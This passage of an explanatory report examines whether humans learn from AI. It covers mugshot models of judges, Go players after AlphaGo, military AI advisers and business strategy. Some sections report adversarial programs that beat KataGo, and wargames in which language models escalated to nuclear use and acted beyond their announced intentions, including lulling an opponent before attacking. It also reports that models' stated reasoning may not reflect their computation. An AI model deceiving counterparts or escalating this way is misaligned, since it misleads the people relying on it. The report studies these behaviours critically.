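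The face might also tell judges something true about risk. Among released defendants, those with a higher predicted chance of jail, based on the photograph, were in fact arrested again more often. The researchers worked out how strong this relationship would have to be to explain the judges' behaviour:

0.6963 / 0.6103 = 1.141

Given how steeply jailing rises with the photograph's score and with predicted rearrest risk, rearrest would have to rise by 1.141 for each unit of the score if risk explained the whole effect. It rose by only 0.6127. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake, though by the same arithmetic risk could explain about half of the effect. A more precise estimate is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and faces may also influence the police.

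The best evidence that appearance affects decisions to jail comes from an experiment in which online volunteers played the judge. The researchers morphed artificial faces to look more or less groomed, or more or less heavy, and gave each one a random charge and criminal record. Volunteers were more likely to jail defendants whose faces looked less groomed or less heavy. Because the charges and records were assigned at random, appearance must have caused the difference, but the volunteers were not judges and their decisions had no real consequences.

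Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle the matter, and suggest some designs. Many courts hold hearings by video and could vary the size of the defendant's image. Courts could also vary defendants' grooming by offering a random half of them a razor and a clean shirt before their hearings, which would be cheap and hard to object to.

### Photographs of people accused of crimes

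Any computer analysis of mugshots has to reckon with the history of reading character from faces. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) trained four classifiers on photographs of 1,856 people and claimed that the classifiers could tell convicted criminals from everyone else. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) argues that such classifiers may have learned something other than criminality. In one study, the model could have been detecting digitised prints. Wu and Zhang took their photographs of non-criminals from the internet, so a difference in image sources might also explain their result. The critique adds that even a mugshot of a convicted person may show someone innocent.

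Ludwig and Mullainathan reply that they predict what judges do, and they reject the idea that a face reveals criminal behaviour. Their data also avoid most of the problem with sources, because every photograph comes from one sheriff's office and has the same grey background. To avoid reinforcing stereotypes, they print only artificial faces of white men, although 69% of the people arrested were Black.

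The distinction between predicting what judges decide and predicting what defendants do is sound but easy to overlook. The researchers found that the photograph's score also predicts rearrest, which a careless reader could take as support for Wu and Zhang. The researchers did not use their model to advise anyone, whereas some courts give judges risk scores. But a court that trained a similar model on past decisions and used it to recommend new ones would repeat whatever judges had done wrong.

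### Language models take over the naming

Ludwig and Mullainathan expected that language models might one day replace the volunteers who named the features. For text, this has largely happened. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) start with texts and an outcome, such as headlines and how many people clicked on them. A network breaks the texts' activation vectors into many features, and the researchers keep those that predict the outcome. A language model then reads texts in which a feature is strong or weak and describes the difference in a phrase. Finally, a language model labels new texts using only that phrase, and the researchers check whether the labels still predict the outcome.

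This follows the same steps as the study of judges, but much faster and without generating artificial examples. However, the checking is somewhat less independent. When people named the features, other people checked the names. If language models do both jobs, they may make the same mistake in both, including one that no human would make.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to records of which chatbot answers people preferred. A few named features accounted for most of what an opaque model could predict. This was a far larger share than the facial features accounted for, though the measures are not directly comparable, perhaps because people find it easier to describe text than faces. Press and Golubev's chess explanations work in much the same way.

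Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan extended the approach to economic theories in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024). They used a network that predicts how people choose between lotteries to search for choices where it predicted people would violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The search found both well-known and new violations, and volunteers then made the predicted mistakes with real money at stake. The output is a set of counterexamples, and theorists still have to work out what they have in common.

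Some researchers avoid opaque models. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each judge and found that small, readable formulas generally captured the judges' decisions. A readable formula can only use factors that already have names, so this method could not have discovered heavy faces as a factor. But it does identify the decisions that a judge's usual rules don't explain, which would be a good place to look for the influence of a defendant's appearance.

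## Go: how professionals changed after AlphaGo

The study of mugshots produced hypotheses about judges, but no judge is known to decide differently because of it. Professional Go players, by contrast, have spent nearly a decade studying with programs stronger than any human. Archives hold the moves of professional games from long before that, so researchers can measure whether professionals now play better.

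In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Players have about 250 moves to choose from each turn, compared with about 35 in chess.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Unlike its successor, AlphaZero, AlphaGo first learned from human play. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, one of its networks learned from 30 million positions to predict where a strong human would play. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself.

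On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's. Players use this move, called a shoulder hit, to stop an opponent's position from growing. They normally play it on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which lets the opponent take a good deal of territory underneath. According to Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *The Legendary Move Picked by the ‘Father of AlphaGo’* reports that some people first took the move for a mistake and only later saw that it had decided the game.

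DeepMind's engineers found that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The move was therefore very unusual by the standards of the human games AlphaGo had learned from, but the figure does not show that people could not have thought of it. SMARTmania reports that AlphaGo gave the same odds to a famous move by Lee, who won the fourth game.

Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts from AlphaZero, cite move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge found only in a machine. But move 37 is a single result rather than a concept, and it was a shoulder hit, a type of move that already had a name. AlphaGo may have been better at choosing when to play it, but only people's later games could show whether they learned from it.

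### Seventy-one years of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, to choose its own best move in each position and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human's:

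decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives its own move 54% and the player's move 51%, the player scores 97.

A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. A game that follows an earlier one for nine moves and departs from it on the tenth scores 50.

The quality of professionals' decisions changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Novelty also jumped, even though each new game adds to the known sequences and so makes it harder to play something new early in a game.

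Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved play by encouraging people to try unfamiliar moves. Before AlphaGo, the first move that made a game different from any earlier one was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, because these novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and all others by 0.60. But each game has only one such move, so its extra improvement adds less than 0.01 points to the average over 60 moves. Most of the gain must have come from the other moves, though leaving familiar sequences early may have helped players indirectly.

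### Had the players just memorised the machine's moves?

About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the improvement remained when Shin and colleagues removed those matches. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of openings are new by move 21. Players' replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's best line, which a memorised sequence would not cover.

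To test whether copying AI moves explained the rise in novelty, researchers had AI play itself to generate 600,000 moves, then added them to the archive as if they dated from just before AlphaGo. Any move players had copied from those games would no longer count as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. That seems right, but their tests may miss players who memorise corner sequences. The four corners are fairly independent early in a game, so a player can use a standard corner sequence, or joseki, on a board that is new as a whole. Some joseki that players have taken from AI are extremely long. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, following one for more than 50 moves without a mistake. The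 600,000 added moves also amount to only about 10,000 openings, a small sample of what players could have seen on their own computers.

### What else changed after 2016?

Comparing play before and after AlphaGo cannot rule out other causes of the improvement, because every professional lived through the same event. Lee's defeat drew attention to Go, which may have led players to train harder. Tournaments may also have changed their time limits. Shin and colleagues adjusted for differences between players, so the arrival of stronger newcomers does not explain the improvement, but this adjustment cannot remove the effects of changes that reached everyone at once. They do not settle whether AI caused the novelty or whether the novelty caused the better moves.

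The measure is also slightly circular. Players learned from programs like KataGo, and KataGo then scored their moves, so a player who had merely copied the kinds of moves it rates highly would score higher. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, offers some reassurance that the score is related to winning, though not very closely. Winners' moves were on average 3.43 percentage points worse than the program's, and losers' moves were 3.88 points worse.

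TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with AI, argues in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that Shin and colleagues' data show only a minimal effect on human performance.

### Seeing the moves and questioning the program

Professionals saw AlphaGo's moves well before they could use a comparable program. DeepMind published some of its games, including 50 that AlphaGo played against itself, but did not release the program. In October 2017, developers released Leela Zero, an open-source program built on similar principles. With the tools that followed, a player could enter any position and see the program's candidate moves, with a win rate for each. The player could also try a different move and see how the program would exploit it.

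Shin, Kim and Kim examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. The gap between the players and the program barely changed in the 19 months after Lee's defeat. It shrank clearly after Leela Zero came out, and almost all of the improvement was in the first 50 moves of a game.

South Korean men must do 18 to 24 months of military service, which provided a comparison group. Most players in the army had neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with AI, and their moves did not improve significantly. After Leela Zero's release, the gap for other players shrank by 0.278 percentage points more than the gap for conscripts. Players who had served before AlphaGo did not fall behind their colleagues in the same way, so military service alone probably does not explain the difference.

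Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learned once they could observe the AI's "reasoning processes" as well as its actions. That phrase overstates what people could see, since win rates and sample lines are also outputs. In Burrell's terms, the release removed the opacity caused by secrecy but not the opacity caused by scale. Professionals improved anyway, apparently because they could now analyze their own games with a program as often as they liked.

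The data on conscripts also provide weaker evidence about timing than about access. Between AlphaGo and Leela Zero, the estimated effect was 0.076 points with a standard error of 0.133, so an effect as large as the later one could have gone unnoticed.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, date the change to February 2017, when an earlier program, Leela, received a major update based on deep learning. They studied the first 30 moves of 24,973 games. Before the update, professionals' moves averaged 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best. Afterwards the gap narrowed by 0.756 points, or about 30%. The improvement started small and grew from quarter to quarter, so this date does not really conflict with the later one. Both studies place the main gains after players could use the programs.

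### Who gained, and do they all play alike now?

Choi and colleagues report that players of all levels improved and that less skilled players improved more. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. The researchers take this as a sign that younger players used the programs more, but they had no records of who used them, and younger players might learn faster from any source.

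If everybody studies with the same few programs, their games may become more alike. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, over 300 years of human games, players' moves increasingly matched those of an AlphaGo-like program, with a steep rise since 2017. Novelty as Shin and colleagues measure it can rise at the same time, because they compare whole sequences of moves, and players can combine the same popular corner patterns in a new order. To tell whether games are becoming more alike, one would need to know how much today's players differ from each other, which neither measure shows.

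The best-known new fashion is to invade a corner, underneath an opponent's stone, within the first few moves. Older books advised waiting, because the invader gains a small corner while the opponent builds a wall facing the centre. The programs invaded early and professionals copied them. Players already knew the invasion, but they learned that the wall is worth less at that stage than they had thought. They can state this lesson in a sentence and use it in their next game. But it corrects the value of something familiar, so calling it a novel concept would be a stretch.

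### Studying with AI in 2026

In April 2026, Shin Jin-seo said that everyone now studies Go with AI, according to Asia Today's *Ten Years of AlphaGo*. He used to look for fights, and has tried to become more like the programs, which play only to win. But he warned other players not to give up their own style.

In July he played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18.5 points. KataGo's estimate of his chance of winning with that lead was 99%, assuming near-perfect play afterwards. Before the match he put his own chance at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *The ‘Human Go’ That Beat AI* (2026). He lost the first game and won the other two.

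The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes Park Jung-sang, a commentator and top professional, as saying that winning even with three handicap stones would have been difficult if people had not spent ten years learning from AI. This is plausible, but there is no match from before AlphaGo for comparison. Some of what Shin Jin-seo had learned was also specific to KataGo. According to Seoul Shinmun's *Two Wins over the Best-Performing AI* (2026), he told reporters that he chose his first corner in the last game with KataGo's tendencies in mind. In the second game, he started a fight that, by KataGo's calculations, lowered his chances of winning the game, but he won the fight.

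### A mistake that amateurs can see

KataGo also has a much more basic weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. The program learned to create positions where a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring and is itself surrounded. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the group. This happened even when KataGo searched as many as ten million times before each move. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

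KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker still won 56% of its games against the improved version, in positions that a human could handle easily.

Beginners at Go soon learn to judge whether an opponent can capture a group of stones. KataGo must have some way of judging this too, or it could not play so well, but it misjudges a shape that rarely comes up in ordinary games. Strong play is evidence that a program's concepts work in common positions, but poor evidence that they match the human concepts we would name them after or that they will work in unusual positions. Agreement between programs is not much of a check either, since the same strategy beat several of them.

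People can catch this mistake by counting the empty points around a group, but counting can't settle whether an early corner invasion gains more than it gives up. If the programs are wrong about some openings, professionals may have learned those errors too.

### Why Go is favourable ground

Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, points out that Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. A program that knows the rules can play itself millions of times and get a clear result from every game, without waiting for real-world results.

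This also makes Go a good subject for human learners. A professional who doubts a program's suggestion can play it out against the program the same evening and, if it fails, start again, having lost only time. Both sides can see the whole board, and the rules are the same in the next tournament. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that games are still a rare example of machines' strategies changing how people solve problems.

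## Military command: advice that officers cannot check by reasoning

A general can't try out a machine's campaign plan the way a Go professional tries out a program's move, because a bad plan gets people killed. Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair argue in *Alien Oracles* (2025) that commanders will still have to act on plans whose reasoning they cannot follow. Hill holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command.

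The argument has three premises. The first is that in some complex domains, advanced AI will have far better strategic judgement than people, because it can find faint patterns in huge amounts of data and practise against itself without human habits. The second is that commanders will find its most creative advice the hardest to understand. The third is that explanations won't help in wartime, because a system can give a comforting account that has little to do with its actual computation, much as parents explain presents with a story about Santa Claus, and nobody will have time to check it. Commanders must then either follow advice they don't understand or risk losing to an enemy who uses AI.

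Hill and Blair propose basing trust on agreement between machines instead. Several independently built systems would work on the same problem, perhaps with different algorithms or training data. If their answers matched, the advice would go to the commander. If they differed, the disagreement would alert people to a hidden bias or bad data. The idea comes from field artillery, where a crew fires only when separate calculations of the aim agree.

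### Sherman understood Grant's plan

The essay opens with Ulysses Grant's plan in 1863, during the American Civil War, to march a Union army deep into enemy territory, cut it off from its supplies and attack Vicksburg from the rear. William Sherman, one of his best generals, thought Grant was walking into a trap that an enemy would gladly have spent a year arranging. Sherman obeyed anyway, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect AI plans to seem as alien to commanders as Grant's plan did to Sherman.

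But Sherman understood the plan. He could say what Grant meant to do and what might go wrong, and he disagreed about the risk. A good plan can look bad to a competent officer, but that is a different problem from a plan whose reasoning nobody can follow. The story is also a selected example. Napoleon outran his supplies too when he marched on Moscow in 1812, and he lost most of his army.

As Hill and Blair mention, Sherman also had a reason to obey Grant, because he knew and trusted him. He had fought under Grant at Shiloh the year before. No AI system has a comparable record of planning real campaigns.

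The earlier cases in this report only partly support the second premise, that creative advice is harder to understand. AlphaZero's chess concepts support it because they were hard to put into words. But the knot theorists' natural slope was new and anyone can calculate it, and AlphaGo's move 37 surprised experts even though it was a familiar type of move. Hill and Blair say only that creative advice will be less *immediately* comprehensible, which is more plausible but matters only when a commander has no time to study the advice.

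Hill and Blair's best example for the first premise is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the computer game StarCraft II. They report that top players called its strategies "unimaginably unusual". Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time without seeing most of what the opponent is doing, and this hidden information makes StarCraft closer to war than Go is. However, AlphaStar first learned from human games and then practised against versions of itself, under fixed rules and with a clear winner every time. The same conditions favour machines in Go, but war has none of them.

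Hill and Blair suggest that a military system could learn from millions of past wargames, which are exercises where people or programs play out a conflict. But League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that dozens of games with human players take months to run. A collection of millions would therefore have to consist almost entirely of games between machines, and a system trained on it might learn only how other machines play.

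### Language models in charge of imaginary countries

Since 2023, researchers have tested language models in the role of national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries, all run by the same model, over 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. It ran each model ten times in each of three starting situations, for a total of 150 simulations.

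To measure escalation, they sorted the actions into six levels of severity, x, from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear attack:

points = 2ˣ − 4

A country that makes one conciliatory move (−2), one show of force (+4) and one non-violent escalation (+12) in a day scores 14.

No model's escalation score fell significantly over the two weeks in any situation, and all built up their armed forces. GPT-3.5 escalated most among the models with safety training. Even when the simulation began without a conflict, its average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1–0.2% of their actions. The version of GPT-4 without safety training, which once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack, used them in about 7%.

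*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, in which a new AI weapon misfires and kills Chinese sailors. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated such teams in 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

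However, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired on, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were readier to let the new weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 also had trouble with instructions. It fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation. The simulated team members agreed with each other in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

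In a Taiwan wargame at George Mason University in December 2023, the human team tried to coerce China, while the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). This was a single exercise, but it counts against the idea that language models are always hawkish.

Those studies used models that are now old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule simulating accidents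 made its already drastic choices more extreme.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Testing its restraint only in games without deadlines would have been badly misleading about how it behaved in games with them. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

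None of these studies supports Hill and Blair's first premise. Payne's win rates show which model beat the others, and Lamparth and colleagues measured how closely models resembled experts. Neither shows that a model's judgement was better than a person's.

### New strategy or familiar patterns?

Payne found that the models behaved much as classic nuclear strategists would have expected. Herman Kahn described conflict as a ladder with many rungs, and the models reasoned about rungs and thresholds. Thomas Schelling explained how a reputation for keeping one's word, or for being slightly mad, can put pressure on an opponent. Claude mostly did what it announced when little was at stake, but went further than announced in 70% of its mid-level actions. Gemini's output described its unpredictability as a tool.

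Some of this may come from Payne's prompts, which mentioned "escalation control" and described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. When a model played that leader, its output described exploiting a reputation that the prompt had supplied.

GPT-5.2 made the most surprising move, in a game where it had shown restraint for 18 turns. Just before the deadline, it launched a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces. The surprise worked, but lulling an enemy before an attack is an old idea in warfare, and Payne is unsure whether GPT-5.2 planned this.

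*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the escalation to the text the models were trained on. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They voice their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training data.

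League and Dawson found something similar in their Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation. The model was apparently repeating history instead of assessing its position. This is close to the opposite of the creativity Hill and Blair expect from an AI military adviser.

But League and Dawson think the games themselves may cause the escalation. They gave two nuclear powers a long-standing border dispute, and the models repeatedly avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times. Their models could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot tell which difference mattered. A few hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the menu separately,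 would probably show which one did.

Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning in plain English, and their plans were not hard to follow. But as the experiments on Claude's arithmetic showed, such accounts may not describe what the model computed, so we can understand a plan without knowing why the model proposed it. Researchers arguing about what caused the escalation are in roughly this position.

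### How much time is there to ask why?

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe asking a group of technology and regional experts to imagine a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and an AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the assistant worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. Hill and Blair cite this Carnegie Endowment study as showing that leaders in a simulated Taiwan crisis hesitated to act on AI advice, but the participants were experts rather than leaders, and the AI was hypothetical.

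This suggests that AI could slow decisions down, but we cannot tell from a discussion of an imaginary assistant how a president would treat a real one. Chivvis and Kavanagh see benefits in the delay, since an assistant that raises neglected options can break up groupthink. They also worry that it could strengthen groupthink. One expert compared the AI to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because junior analysts might not dare to contradict it.

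The workshop also raised the problem that officials may misread an enemy who uses AI. If they assume that everything the enemy's system does is intentional, they may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when an AI-enabled weapon was involved than when only a human operator was.

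Hill and Blair's third premise depends on how quickly officers must decide. The crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds, so nobody will study an explanation. But strategic decisions usually allow more time. Payne notes that President Kennedy's advisers recorded 43 hours of meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, and Grant's campaign against Vicksburg took months.

With that much time, officers can check much of a plan without knowing how a machine arrived at it. A staff that received Grant's plan from a computer could still work out how much food the army needed, whether the farms along the route could supply it, and where boats could cross the Mississippi. But they could not check the computer's forecast of how the enemy would react. A human general's forecast is uncertain too, but other officers can question him about it and know how he has judged such things before.

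### Five machines that agree

Consensus would be very useful if the systems made their mistakes independently. Suppose each of five systems is wrong 20% of the time about whether a plan will work. The chance that at least three are wrong together is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

A majority vote would therefore be wrong about 5.8% of the time. If the five systems always made the same mistakes, the vote would be wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single system.

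Real systems are likely to fall somewhere in between. For a simple model of this, suppose that in some share of cases all five are right or wrong together, and in the rest they err independently:

| Share of cases decided together | Majority is wrong | All five agree | Wrong when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 13% | 66% | 15% |
| 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |

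If the systems were independent, a commander who acted only on their unanimous advice would be wrong one time in a thousand. If the systems were bound to be all right or all wrong together in just a tenth of cases, the commander would be wrong about one time in twenty. Shared errors would also make unanimous advice more common, even as it became less reliable.

Different AI systems will probably share some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The questions were not about strategy, but shared errors appear in other fields too. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models all still placed ATP in a protein pocket that could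 no longer hold it, and the same trick beat several Go programs.

Payne's games contain a possible example from strategy. The menu included eight conciliatory options, from a small concession to surrender. In about 650 choices, no model from any of the three companies chose one of them, even when losing. If conceding was ever the right decision, a panel of these three models would have agreed on the wrong one. This may not have been an error, because a model playing to win has little reason to surrender.

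The models differed in other ways. For example, GPT-5.2 was often passive when Claude was aggressive, and a panel would have exposed that. A commander can therefore learn from disagreement between systems, but learns much less from their agreement unless someone has measured how often they fail together.

This difficulty is easy to miss in the comparison with artillery. Two soldiers who calculate a gun's aim separately will catch each other's slips, but if their printed tables are wrong, both will miss by the same distance. Gunners discover this kind of error by watching where the shell lands. League and Dawson make a similar point about running a single model many times. If a butcher rests his thumb on the scale, weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer, and only a comparison with something outside the scale will reveal the error. Advice about nuclear war cannot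 be checked this way, because there is fortunately nothing to compare it with.

### A plan that only one system finds

Requiring agreement also tends to remove the unusual plans that Hill and Blair most want. Suppose there is an excellent but unorthodox plan, and each of five systems has an independent 10% chance of proposing it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The chance that at least three do is 0.9%. The panel would often contain the brilliant plan but almost never recommend it. Grant's plan would also have failed the test, because he and Sherman disagreed even though both were excellent generals.

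One could instead show each proposal to the other systems and ask them to evaluate it. This should help, because recognising a good idea is often easier than having it. But if the others still reject the plan, Hill and Blair's procedure sends the disagreement to a human commander. Their second and third premises imply that the commander cannot understand such a plan and has no time to investigate it. The procedure therefore works better for ordinary advice than for the plans officers most need help judging.

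In *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) proposes shifting attention from the reliability of models to how well people and machines work together. This seems more promising for the hard cases. A commander who has trained with a system for years may have some sense of when its odd suggestions are worth a closer look, although military exercises cannot teach this as quickly as games of Go do.

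### Can a machine guess what an enemy is up to?

All of this assumes that machines could be good strategists, which Hunter and Bowen deny in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Journal of Strategic Studies, 2023). They argue that machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases, whereas war requires abduction, or finding the best explanation for a puzzling fact. They conclude that more data and computing power will not solve the problem, because induction cannot replace abduction.

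Suppose an enemy column stops a day's march from an undefended town. Induction from earlier halts might suggest that it has run out of fuel. An officer who also knows that the column's radios have gone silent, and that the enemy's foreign minister has just left for a neutral capital, might guess that a ceasefire is coming, even though there may be no similar case to generalise from.

This difference is real, but Hunter and Bowen infer too much from the way these systems learn. A language model that learned by induction from text can still produce explanations of new events. In Payne's games, Claude kept going further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude either misjudged how others would read its actions or could not control its own escalation. This has the form of abduction, though Payne thinks the explanation was wrong and that Claude was doing it on purpose. Experiments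 are needed to find out how well models do this, and a better model might do it better.

France's repeated invasions of Russia are better evidence for Hunter and Bowen's argument. Another game supports a second part of it, that commanders need several kinds of inference and "the good judgement to know when to use each one" (quoted in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*). In that game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike. This explanation was right, but Gemini still predicted another empty threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked.

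### What armies already use

Most publicly known military uses of AI are narrower than strategy. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to treating them as one technology, because a criticism of one system may not apply to another. They describe how MetaConstellation, made by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and social media posts to identify vehicles or changes in terrain. They also discuss Clearview AI, which has offered Ukraine a face recognition system of unclear reliability and claims to have collected two billion pictures from Russian social media.

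The US military's Project Maven uses AI to search drone footage for possible targets. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, opaque advice had grave consequences but contained no new concept, because the army already used the category "suspected militant".

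Weapons and aircraft also use AI. *How AI with 'nurtured consciousness' could transform warfare* (James and Brahimi, 2025) reports that Ukrainian drones switched to AI-assisted navigation when Russian jamming cut their links during an attack on airfields in June 2025. In 2020 a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights staged by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly by using head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid for human pilots because of the risk of collision. Of these examples, this is probably the closest to an unorthodox machine tactic, but the program had its opponent's exact position at all times, and pilots already knew about head-on attacks.

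None of the uses described here involved a strategy that a machine originated, and Hill and Blair do not cite one. Rivera and colleagues mention that the Pentagon was testing five language models as planners in 2023, but the conflict was simulated, so the tests do not show that an army has carried out a machine's plan. Armies keep their plans secret, so an example could exist without the public knowing. For now, the argument that machines are better strategists than people rests mainly on chess, Go and StarCraft.

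## Company strategy: whether AI can find what rivals have missed

Researchers can test AI's business advice in ways that are impossible for advice about war, because companies try out strategies far more often than armies do and investors judge business plans every day. Companies also have a special reason to want a plan nobody else has thought of. If a chatbot advises a café to sell coffee by subscription, and no other café in town does it, that café may win customers from the others. But if every café gets the same advice from the chatbot and follows it, none of them gains an advantage, and the benefit goes mostly to people who drink a lot of coffee.

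The management scholar Jay Barney gave the standard definition of competitive advantage in 1991. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on language models in strategy, quotes him as saying that an advantage comes from a strategy "not simultaneously being implemented by any current or potential competitors". For the advantage to last, rivals must also be unable to copy the strategy later. In *Need a Business Plan?*, published by the McCombs School of Business, Harsh Ketkar of the University of Texas says, "Everyone now has access to high-level strategic decision-making." He means this as good news, but it is a problem for any firm that hopes to get ahead by using the same tools as its rivals.

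Firms that use the same AI tool may still get different answers from it. A café can give a chatbot its own sales records, and the café may have something its rivals lack, such as a site next to the station. The main question is whether AI can find profitable plans that well-equipped rivals would miss.

### Kelvin, the ostrich and the Wright brothers

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Felin and Holweg argue that AI cannot find what rivals have missed. In their view, AI is backward-looking and imitative because it learns statistical patterns from existing data and predicts whatever fits them. They argue that people can hold a belief that the evidence doesn't yet support, work out what would have to happen for it to come true, and run experiments that produce the missing evidence. They call a mismatch between belief and evidence a data-belief asymmetry. Psychologists usually treat it as a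 bias, but Felin and Holweg think new knowledge depends on it.

The main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that a machine carrying a person never would. The astronomer Simon Newcomb added that even the condor struggled to fly after a large meal. Lord Kelvin had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. In 1903, a few weeks before the Wright brothers flew, Samuel Langley's piloted aircraft failed in public, and The New York Times estimated that success would take between one and ten million years.

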